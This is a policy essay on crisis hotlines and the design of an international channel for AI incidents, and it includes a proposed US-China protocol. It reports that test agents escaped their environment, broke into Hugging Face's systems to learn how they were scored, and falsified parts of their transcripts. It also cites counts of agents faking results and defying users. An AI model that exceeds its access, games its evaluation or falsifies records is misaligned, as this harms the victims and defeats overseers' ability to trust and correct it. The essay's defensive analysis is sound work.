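| March 1977 | Arms control talks | A friendlier tone after an angry letter | Answered by ordinary channels; Soviet officials privately asked Carter not to use the line this way again |
| October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Help in restraining Syria | Agreed to cooperate and asked him to restrain Israel |
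| February 1979 | China's attack on Vietnam | To allay suspicion of American collusion | Told him to direct his appeals to China |
| September 1979 | Soviet brigade in Cuba | Its removal | Refused |
| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Withdrawal | Ignored the demand |
| December 1980 | Unrest in Poland | To deter a Soviet invasion | No recorded reply on the line |

Simon and Simon don't count any of these as an emergency between the superpowers. Carter's staff had told him the line was for crises, but after he first used it outside one, the next use was easier to justify. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, argued for using it over Poland partly by pointing out that they had used it outside a crisis before.

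The exchange about Vietnam came closest to the line's original purpose. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping had visited Washington shortly before China attacked, and Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev, truthfully, that he and Deng had not planned the attack together. But he left this out of his message, and instead condemned the attack and lectured Brezhnev about restraint. Brezhnev, who was already worried that the two had coordinated, replied by asking whether the timing of Deng's visit was "a simple coincidence".

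There is less evidence that the line has been used for accidents. According to a story that Ruhl traces to a British tabloid and doubts, the Soviet Union used it in December 1984 to warn Washington about a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg and came down in Finland. No hotline message is known from November 1983, when Soviet officials apparently mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations to attack.

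### A warning about an election

A line between leaders is a poor way to send routine notices, so in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow staffed around the clock. The centers exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require and let experts talk without going through heads of government. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended this link to cyber incidents, so that either government could ask about an intrusion that seemed to come from the other's territory.

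On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the vote. Three weeks earlier, it had publicly accused the Russian government of directing the theft of emails from American political organizations, and President Barack Obama had raised the matter with Vladimir Putin in person in September. American officials saw no sign on election day that anyone had altered the count. But WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails from the Clinton campaign's chairman until the last days of the campaign.

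This cannot be counted as even a partial success, because there is no good public evidence that Russia had planned to tamper with the count or that the message dissuaded it. Obama said in December that he had seen no further tampering after his September conversation with Putin. If that conversation worked, there was little left for the later message to achieve. The message also could not offer Moscow much of the benefit of privacy that Kurizaki describes, because Washington had already made the accusation in public.

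In this case, a working-level office delivered an official warning quickly and left a record of it. That is better evidence of what the link can do than of what deters a government. Whether a government heeds a warning depends on what it thinks the sender will do next, and a warning sent through the centres is no more or less credible on that point than the same warning delivered through an embassy.

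### An accident and a ceasefire in South Asia

India and Pakistan have had several chances to use their hotlines. Miller describes one hotline between their foreign ministries and another between their directors general of military operations, the officers who run each army's day-to-day operations.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu and killed no one. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. According to Ruhl, Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike, and the two countries reportedly did not activate their hotline.

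This was a very clear occasion for India to call, because the event was dangerous and India knew more about it than Pakistan could. A call made before Pakistan traced the missile would also have been relatively easy to believe. India lost that advantage by waiting, and Pakistan had to choose its response without an explanation. Pakistani restraint, and perhaps luck in where the missile fell, kept the incident from getting worse. The most likely reasons for India's silence are confusion within its air force and embarrassment, which better equipment would not fix.

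In May 2025 the military line helped India and Pakistan stop a conflict. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought with missiles, drones and artillery for several days. On the afternoon of 10 May Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air at 5 p.m. Indian time. Each side accused the other of violations that evening, but the ceasefire then largely held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

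The call did not make the two sides want to stop. American officials had already spent many hours on the phone with both governments, and President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. India denies that anyone mediated. The same line had also been of little use three days earlier, when, by the Indian general's account, his counterpart rebuffed his attempt to explain the first strikes.

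Even so, the call probably helped the two armies settle on a stopping point in a way that American diplomats could not easily have done for them. Schelling pointed out that enemies who both want to stop may still fail to find a stopping point if they can only signal through their actions, whereas if they can talk, they can choose an arbitrary one. Five o'clock was arbitrary in this sense. The two officers also directed the forces that would have to stop, so neither had to wonder whether the other could deliver what he promised.

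### How much the record can prove

The case for hotlines relies heavily on testimony from people who used them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times, and quotes Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary in 1983, who called it "invaluable in major crises". He may well have been right, but neither government has ever published a full list of messages, and the declassified ones may not be typical. Officials might release successes and withhold embarrassments, or the best successes might still be secret because they involved something sensitive, so nobody outside government knows which way the public record is skewed.

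A complete archive would not settle the matter either, because governments that build a line have often already decided that they want to avoid a war. In 1963, for example, Moscow and Washington agreed to a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, although the idea had made no progress before it. If they then had fewer crises as dangerous as that one, the line may be partly responsible, or fear after the crisis may have led to both the agreement and the decrease in dangerous crises.

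An invented example shows how misleading it could be to simply compare rival states that have hotlines with those that don't. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rival states, 50 with improving relations and 50 with worsening relations. Hotlines make no difference, and 10% of the improving pairs and 30% of the worsening pairs have a serious clash. If 40 of the improving pairs and 10 of the worsening pairs have a hotline, then 7 of the 50 pairs with a hotline have a clash (14%), compared with 13 of the 50 without one (26%). The comparison would wrongly suggest that hotlines cut the risk almost in half.

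Comparing crises instead of pairs of states could produce the opposite error, making hotlines seem harmful. If leaders use the line only when they are really afraid, the crises with messages will be worse on average than those without.

Ruhl concludes that the effect is highly uncertain and may not be positive. But he thinks even a small benefit during a nuclear war could be very valuable. He roughly estimates a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war, which would kill 1 million people if it stayed limited and 1 billion if it escalated fully. If a line survived the first strikes and cut the chance of full escalation from 20% to 19.98%, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average. That reduction of 0.02 percentage points is an assumption, and no hotline has ever been tested in a nuclear war. Ruhl doubts that existing lines would survive one.

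He suggests experiments as a cheaper way to learn more. Researchers could put teams through a simulated nuclear crisis, randomly give only some of them a working line, and compare how often each group escalates. He estimates that a game with 100 to 200 players would cost $25,000 to $50,000. Players don't fear for their families, so the results would be weak evidence about real leaders, but the lines would be assigned at random, which has never happened in real crises.

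Miller is more favourable. He grants that a line can carry threats and lies as easily as reassurance, and that leaders can ignore it, but he calls it an insurance policy worth having. The cases in this section mostly support a modest version of his view. They contain one fairly clear example of a message that prevented a misunderstanding, over the *Liberty*, and one of a call that settled the terms on which two armies stopped fighting. In both, the caller had a plain fact or a precise proposal to convey, and the other side had its own reasons to want it. The line was much less useful when the caller wanted the other side to give something up, as Carter did over Afghanistan.

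### The seat-belt objection

Chinese analysts often object that American proposals for hotlines and rules for military encounters would encourage risk-taking, comparing them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. In their view, the danger in the seas and skies near China comes from American ships and aircraft that operate close to its coast. They argue that some fear of what might happen keeps Washington careful, and that it would send more ships and aircraft if it knew a phone call would contain any accident.

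The argument is coherent and not unique to China. Schelling wrote that a working communication system does not always help a party facing a threat. Ruhl acknowledges that doubt about whether a line would work might deter escalation, because neither side could count on being able to explain its actions.

Whether a hotline does more harm than good depends on how much extra risk states take because they have it. Suppose, for illustration, that two militaries have 100 close encounters a year, each with a 1% chance of turning into a serious clash. They can expect one clash a year. If a hotline halves that chance, they can expect one every two years, and they would need more than 200 encounters a year before the hotline made them less safe. So even if a hotline emboldens one side, it does net harm only if the extra risk-taking outweighs the whole benefit.

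There is little sign that the lack of a reliable line restrained American patrols much, though nobody has measured this well. If it had, patrols should have become rarer after April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and Chinese leaders did not respond to American attempts to reach them. The flights resumed within weeks and continued for years. Washington seems to have judged them worth the risk of another collision. If so, a reliable line would not have changed its plans much.

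The objection is stronger against a hotline that comes with a promise of forgiveness. A government that expects its rival to accept "it was an accident" every time has less reason to prevent accidents, and it can also stage some. A hotline alone doesn't oblige anyone to accept an explanation. Pakistan could have listened to India's explanation in March 2022 and still demanded an inquiry, compensation or something harsher, but it would have known more about what had hit it when it decided.

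## How a channel has to be built to work

India reportedly did not use its hotline to Pakistan when one of its missiles went astray in March 2022. The equipment for a crisis channel is the easy part, but somebody at each end also needs permission to call, a rule about which events to call about, and a way to show that the call is genuine. The two governments have to settle all this beforehand, because neither will want to negotiate it while dealing with an intruder in its network.

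### Who answers, and what they may decide

Leaders can make promises that no official can, but they aren't always available and know little about server logs. Engineers can compare technical evidence within minutes but can't promise that their government will hold back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would connect senior AI and cybersecurity officials so that neither side mistakes a rapid AI development for a sign of imminent aggression. Connecting these officials is a sensible compromise if they can quickly reach both a minister and an engineer.

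A duty officer's authority to act without approval matters more than their rank. In June 1967, Washington took far longer to approve a reply than the hotline took to transmit it. On an AI channel, the duty officer should be able to acknowledge a call, send a short warning and question developers without asking anyone first. Apologies, accusations and offers of compensation can wait for a minister's approval.

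Somebody also needs the power to stop the agents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists clearly defined authority to take disruptive action among the conditions for an effective response. The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in show what can happen without it. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, responders traced odd network activity on 27 June to a test of its agents' hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not yet see why the agents' communication with each other mattered. A government official who called the company that week would have reached people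 who knew only part of what had happened and had no reason to think it concerned anyone abroad.

OpenAI now plans to decide in advance who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve notices to affected parties. Governments would have to do the same and pay for the staff. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness, so keeping both a diplomat and an engineer on duty would take about ten. A mailbox is cheaper, but OpenAI's email to Australia sat in one for almost 36 hours.

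### The trigger

The two governments can decide which events require a call based on how much harm an event causes, what kind of event it is, or how unsure the party with the problem is.

California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, provides an example of a severity trigger. Its thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). There is little room to dispute whether an event has passed such a threshold, but by then the harm has already happened. The Hugging Face intrusion came nowhere near either figure. Lower thresholds would catch more incidents, but they would also require calls about events that worry no one, such as a long chatbot outage with an obvious cause.

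A trigger based on the type of event can work before anyone is hurt. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to AI that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, to the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to a developer's loss of control. Any such list covers only what its writers thought of. Early in 2026 few people would have thought to list "agents leave each other notes in a software store", though this is how the agents at OpenAI began to cooperate. Broad wording can cover too much. For example, "an agent left its test environment" also covers an agent that merely looked at a public web page. METR, a research organization that studies what AI models can do, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users'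 intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A foreign ministry would need to hear about very few of these incidents.

Gomez and colleagues combined eight criteria into one procedure and tried it on ten incidents. They classified five as needing international coordination, two as worth an alert, and three as needing no international response. They chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, so the exercise is better evidence of where definitions fail than of how often they fail. Two of their choices suit a crisis channel well. They count small incidents with a shared cause together, and they leave out intent, because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours and may need to call the other government to find out.

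Their first criterion, whether AI was a cause, suits a channel less well. They excluded an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A ministry with an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder is a program or a person, and it should be able to use the channel to ask before it knows.

The third kind of trigger, a statement such as "we may have lost control of a system", allows the earliest warning but produces the most false alarms. Suppose a country's developers briefly suspect a loss of control 400 times a year, and in 4 of these cases an agent has reached a system in the other country. The other government would get more than one message a day, and 99% of them would not concern it. If the rule also required some sign that the agent had left the developer's own network, perhaps 40 messages would remain, covering 3 of the 4 real cases. The narrower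 rule would miss one real case and avoid 359 irrelevant messages. That is worthwhile for ordinary break-ins but perhaps not for break-ins at hospitals or early-warning radars, and the parties could use the broader rule for those alone.

An uncertainty trigger also fails when a developer is confident and wrong. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew that agents were misbehaving but thought they could leave the agents running. No one can prove afterwards, either, that an official had doubts and kept quiet about them.

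| Trigger | Tends to miss | Tends to over-report | Earliest call by the developer's side in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Near misses; many small harms with one cause | Large failures with an obvious innocent cause | None |
| Type of event | Anything the list's authors did not foresee | Trivial breaches of a broadly worded rule | Late May if the list includes unauthorized internet access; 20 July if it includes only access to someone else's systems |
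| Uncertainty | Cases where the developer is confident and wrong | Ordinary bugs and brief scares | About 5 July |

It seems best to let either side start a call. A party should call when it suspects, even if it isn't sure, that an AI system run from its territory has gained access to a system in the other party's territory. The victim should also be able to call with questions. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers usually see the danger first, but in July 2026 Hugging Face knew about the attack several days before OpenAI did. A channel built only for warnings would have gone unused while the victim had an urgent question.

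### Text, voice or data

The designers of the 1963 link chose text, and most of their reasons still hold. Officials can check a written message before they send it, the recipient can show it to advisers, and both sides keep the same record. Voice is better for a quick exchange between engineers who are shutting something down together, provided they confirm in writing what they agreed.

CATALINK, the best-developed recent design for a hotline, also relies on text. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, designed it to link the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states, in pairs or larger groups. The institute's *About CATALINK* describes three parts: a small dedicated device called the Puck, on which leaders would type; the Broker, which would choose a route for each message; and a permanently active radio network on several wavelengths, which would be one of those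 routes. The designers hope the network would still work after a nuclear exchange.

CATALINK is a proposed system that would supplement existing hotlines, with each government deciding who uses it. Its designers publish their code and keep it short enough for users to know what every line does, and each state would build its own devices from parts it trusts. The Nautilus Institute's workshop report *Last Chance* (2020) calls this "radical simplicity". The Institute for Security and Technology announced in May 2025 that Switzerland and Germany had promised support through 2027, but CATALINK is still at the design stage, and no design can ensure that a leader will answer.

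In an AI incident, the two sides need to compare addresses, account names and times, as well as pass short messages between leaders. These records can be large, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions an attack log of more than 17,000 events. But a ministry will be reluctant to open a file from a government it suspects of breaking into its systems. The safest arrangement is probably to send only plain text, including short lists, over the line itself, and to read larger files on a separate computer that connects to nothing else.

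Each side on the Moscow–Washington link writes in its own language, so the recipient gets exactly the words the sender's government approved, but the sender never sees the translation. Messages about AI could easily be mistranslated. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a note about a "safety incident", meaning an accident, could reach a minister as a "security incident", which sounds more like an attack. A bilingual glossary and a few dozen ready-made sentences would prevent most such mistakes.

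### Proof that the caller is genuine

Officials using a channel have to prove their identity with something that an impostor can't copy from public recordings. Those who had met could once recognize each other by voice, but in July 2025 the US State Department warned that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and had contacted three foreign ministers. A familiar face on a video call is no more reliable than a voice.

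In the CATALINK design, the two parties meet in person to exchange encryption keys before they send any messages. A key is a long string of characters needed to read the messages. If the designers add the usual checks, the receiving device will also reject any message written or altered by someone without the key. The tapes handed over at embassies under the 1963 arrangement served much the same purpose.

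Someone might still steal a key, so each side should require two officers to send a message and should replace its keys on a schedule. If a request would be hard to undo, such as disconnecting a network, the recipient should also call back through another route, using contact details it already holds. A real warning might also arrive with an expired key because somebody forgot to renew it. The officer on duty should mark such a message as unconfirmed and check it rather than delete it.

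Verifying who sent a message does not ensure that the message is true. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes a message board where the OpenAI agents could at first post under any name, and some agents were impersonated. Some then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but the agents continued to share a false belief that their test would end with an inspection of their records, and they put great effort into deceiving a nonexistent inspector.

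### Reply times and drills

A caller who hears nothing needs to know whether the equipment has failed, the other side is refusing to answer, or an official is still gathering the facts. Separate deadlines for each stage of the response help. The receiving device can confirm receipt at once, a person can acknowledge the message within 15 minutes, and a reply can follow within the hour, even if it says only "we are asking our developers and will write again at 14:00". If the officer always writes on time, the caller can treat a missed deadline as a warning.

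An hour is a short but realistic time in which to deliver an urgent message. American agencies once took nine and a half hours to get critical intelligence to the White House. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), citing a declassified CIA history, reports that a dedicated system called CRITIC cut this to less than an hour in its first year. CRITIC messages automatically take precedence over all others. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), American nuclear power plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity, and then keep the regulator informed. The paper proposes that AI companies first send a brief account of the events, their effects and the measures taken.

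A short deadline means the first message will contain very little, and the parties should accept this. If officials have to explain the cause in that message, they will either miss the deadline or guess. The deadline should be counted from when somebody first suspects an incident, because confirmation can take weeks. This may lead lawyers to advise staff not to write down their suspicions, which is one more reason to state in the agreement that a report admits no fault.

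During the Cold War, operators in Washington and Moscow tested their line every hour. They took turns sending passages of literature and other neutral text. The tests revealed faults before anyone needed the line, and would also have shown quite soon if the other side had stopped answering.

Test messages exercise the equipment and the operators but not the officials above them. Governments also need drills in which a duty officer gets a worrying but incomplete report on a Sunday, can't reach the minister and has to decide what to send. The Hugging Face attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates national preparedness on whether a country has a plan, coordination between agencies, reviews after incidents and emergency exercises with AI scenarios held since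 2024. A country could meet all these criteria without ever having practised with the rival it would need to call.

### A second route

The old Moscow–Washington cable once failed because a Finnish farmer ploughed through it, and the radio circuit was the backup for such failures. An AI incident is a harder test because whatever causes the emergency may also make the channel unusable. During the July attack, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and its private network. A company or ministry in that position can't safely discuss the intruder over its usual accounts, since the intruder may be reading the messages.

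The backup therefore has to work as independently of the main line as possible. Suppose each of two routes is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. But if one failure in five disables both, because they share a supplier or a login system, both are down about 0.2% of the time, or 20 times as often. A sealed phone that uses a different network and holds none of the ministry's ordinary passwords might be a better second route than an expensive copy of the first. Failing that, an embassy can carry a message by hand, though this is slow.

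### What to leave out

To protect itself, a victim needs to know which of its systems the agents reached, when, through which accounts, and whether they have stopped. It rarely needs to know the exact technique, and a rival that learns the technique may use it elsewhere. The sender can usually leave it out and describe only the effects and the protective steps.

Warning another government about a software flaw is difficult when both countries use the same software. Naming the product before a fix exists shows the other government where to look for a weakness, but withholding the name may leave the victim exposed. It seems best to tell the software's maker first, as OpenAI did on 6 July with the flaw its agents had found, and to give the other government a precaution it can take without knowing the details, such as taking a certain kind of server offline. Sometimes the precaution will reveal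 the flaw, and the sender has to decide which risk is worse.

The parties can compare some secrets without revealing them. A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from data, and the same data always produces the same code. If both sides calculate hashes of the stolen passwords they have found and two codes match, they know they are investigating the same break-in. This works for long random passwords, because nobody can work backwards from the code, but it doesn't hide ordinary internet addresses. There are only about 4 billion of the common kind, so a computer can hash them all and see which one matches.

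Asking also carries a risk. If a ministry lists everything it has found, a guilty government learns which of its tools remain undiscovered. The ministry can start with two or three details that an innocent government could check and withhold the rest.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

On 3 August 2026, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked readers of *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and concluded that this "would be an international crisis". The dates let us test a channel on such a case. Suppose the victim had been a foreign ministry, the developer's government had not ordered the attack, and a perfect line had connected the two governments.

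| Date | What the victim or the developer knew | What the developer's government could truthfully have said |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents broke in; OpenAI did not know | "We ordered no such thing and know of no such activity" |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, using an unknown model | "We don't know whether one of our developers is involved, and we are asking them" |
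| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | The same |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to agents exceeding their limits on its own network | "A developer here is stopping a test that went wrong. Nothing links it to you so far" |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials | "Agents from this developer were probably responsible" |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirmed it publicly | "They were. The company thinks they were looking for answers to a test" |
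| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports | "About 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored" |

More than eight days passed between the agents' first success against Hugging Face and the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. A faster channel could have saved a few hours at most, whereas better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved a week. A channel can only pass on what the sender knows, and for most of that time OpenAI knew nothing useful. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches responses to classes of incident but explicitly leaves out detection, verification and international coordination, which were the hard parts in July 2026.

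A confident denial would have been the most dangerous thing to say in those eight days. An official could have sincerely assured the ministry on 16 July that no company in his country was involved. Four days later that assurance would have looked like a lie, and his government would have found it much harder to persuade anyone that the agents had acted without orders. An official in that position should say only that he knows of no involvement, and name the developers he has asked.

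The two companies solved the puzzle by combining what each had found. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have been nearly so sure on its own. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

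A channel can help with attribution if it lets both sides compare fragments of evidence. If the ministry had sent such a server name on 16 July and asked whose it was, the answer might have arrived up to four days earlier. Contact alone was not enough. The two companies were already talking on 17 July, but OpenAI asked only whether the break-in had affected its own data.

Earlier signals might also have helped a ministry interpret the attack. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. If a routine notice on 6 July had reported that agents at an American company had broken out of bounds during a test, a ministry that remembered it ten days later would have had more reason to suspect an accident, though the notice would not have stopped the attack. In the earlier numerical example, such a notice could have raised the ministry's estimate of the chance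 of an accident from 40% to the 50% it needed to hold back. But OpenAI would have had to tell its government, and in early July it thought it had dealt with the problem.

Later messages would have needed correcting. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that all the evidence pointed to models intent on finding test solutions. Five weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, but a ministry that had accepted the first explanation might wonder what else would change. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that changing such claims is not a failure if it is done openly, and that a dated correction preserves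 what people knew and when.

The developer's own records can also mislead it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. A government that passed on such a transcript could deceive its rival without meaning to. The researchers' inquiry also had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, OpenAI set the period they could study, and they had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. Even so, a rival government would probably trust them more than the company alone. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents, which would also give two governments a better basis for closing a case.

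### A model protocol

The text below is illustrative, and no government has adopted it. The 60-day limit in its last clause leaves enough time for an investigation like OpenAI's, which took 37 days from the discovery on 20 July to the published report.

1. *Trigger.* A party calls when it has reason to suspect that an AI system run from its territory has acted without authorization on a system in the other's territory. A party that finds an intrusion it can't explain may call to ask about it, whether or not it knows that AI is involved. Neither has to show damage or intent.

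2. *First message, within one hour of the suspicion.* The duty officer gives the time, the systems that may be affected, what the party has done so far, what it does not know, and when it will write again. The message contains no cause and no blame, and the officer needs nobody's approval to send it. The other side acknowledges it within 15 minutes. If it does not, the sender repeats the message by the second route and then through the embassy.

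3. *Second message, within 24 hours.* The party states whether the activity has stopped, which developers it has asked and what they answered. It adds a few details for comparison, such as times, account names and hashes of stolen passwords, and recommends precautions. It does not deny involvement on behalf of a developer it has not asked.

4. *Third message, within seven days.* The party gives its best account of whose system it was, what instructions the system had and who approved them. It states how sure it is of each point and what evidence it can hand over, and it corrects earlier messages by date. Until the activity stops, it also writes every 24 hours, even if it has nothing new.

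5. *Limits.* No party has to describe a technique or an unrepaired flaw. Neither may treat a message as an admission of fault.

6. *Closing the case.* The case closes when both parties confirm in writing that the activity has stopped, and the affected party has checked the other's account against records that the other did not control. If they still disagree about cause or intent after 60 days, they record both versions and close the case. Either may reopen it if new evidence appears.

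## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have publicly settled very little of what that protocol covers. In September 2026 they promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

### From Geneva to New York

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after their presidents had agreed on the idea the previous November. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate,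 while the United States wanted a specialized forum for managing risk. China also objected in Geneva to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to its foreign ministry's account in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the Geneva talks modest. Later in 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new talks. The Geneva arrangement did not outlast the Biden administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to who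 had staffed it.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in reviving the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic's new model Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, where he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the two sides might at best agree on basic definitions at a first meeting, such as what a frontier model is (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Washington Examiner).

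At that meeting, in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent said the next day he wanted "an incident line, so that we have constant communications". The two sides would then work out protocols for the main dangers, including uncontrollable agents and non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

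China's commerce ministry described the Manhattan session as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). A foreign ministry official had led China's delegation in Geneva. The officials who negotiate over tariffs and minerals were now also responsible for AI incidents. They speak to each other often, but a trade dispute could easily push AI off their agenda.

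### The September texts

The two governments announced the result as Xi's state visit ended, Washington late on Friday 25 September and Beijing on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match almost word for word. They differ as follows:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of" it |
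| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

Both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish the channel, so neither claimed that it already existed. The timing differs slightly, since the American text uses "by" November and the Chinese text uses "in" November. A meeting in October would have met the American wording but not the Chinese, and a meeting in December meets neither.

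"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Bessent had spoken of "AI Dialogues" on the Monday of that week. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, and China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The choice of word matters mainly if the two governments use it to mean different things. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that is far better than people at nearly everything, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face probably don't meet that standard. An official who didn't want to report an incident could therefore argue that no superintelligence was involved. A sentence in the protocol stating that "AI" and "super intelligence" cover the same systems would close this loophole.

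The word "incident" may cause more trouble. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define it. In the Manhattan talks, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, which would exclude many break-ins. Speaking to VOA, Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government will not use the channel to announce its own deliberate attack, but it might well report one by a criminal group, and the September wording leaves open whether it should.

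### Whose systems count

Before the summit, officials on both sides had prepared proposals that covered warnings of rogue AI anywhere in the world. Bessent's description on 10 November was narrower. He spoke of either government swiftly notifying the other of a serious incident involving "its" own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He may have been simplifying for an audience, and neither official text contains this limit. If the protocol did adopt it, the two versions would differ in cases like these, which are hypothetical apart from the third:

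| Incident | Each side reports its own models | Each side reports whatever it detects |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's agents enter a Chinese ministry's network | Washington warns Beijing once it knows whose agents they are | Washington warns Beijing as soon as it notices the intrusion |
| A criminal uses a freely downloadable Chinese model to attack an American hospital | Unclear | Beijing warns Washington if it notices |
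| An American company's agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | Washington informs Beijing, if the incident is serious enough | The same, and Beijing informs Washington if it notices first |
| A developer in a third country loses control of agents that spread to both countries | Nobody has to report | Whoever notices first warns the other |

The narrower rule makes sense because a government can question its own developers and so can say something useful about their models. Reporting every rogue system it detected would reveal which foreign networks it watches, so a government required to do that would probably keep quiet in many cases.

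But "its models" is a poor description of software that anyone can download. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so neither the developers nor Beijing can see how other people use them. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were reportedly using (UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識*). He could hardly expect Beijing to report all such attacks, though they are among the incidents Washington most wants to hear about.

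The narrower rule also works badly in the first days of an incident. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked, nobody outside knew which developer's model was responsible, so no government would have had a duty to report. A better rule would require reports only about systems that a country's own developers or operators run, and let either side use the channel to warn or ask about any other system.

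### November

In his speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times). China had not mentioned testing in its summary of the September agreement.

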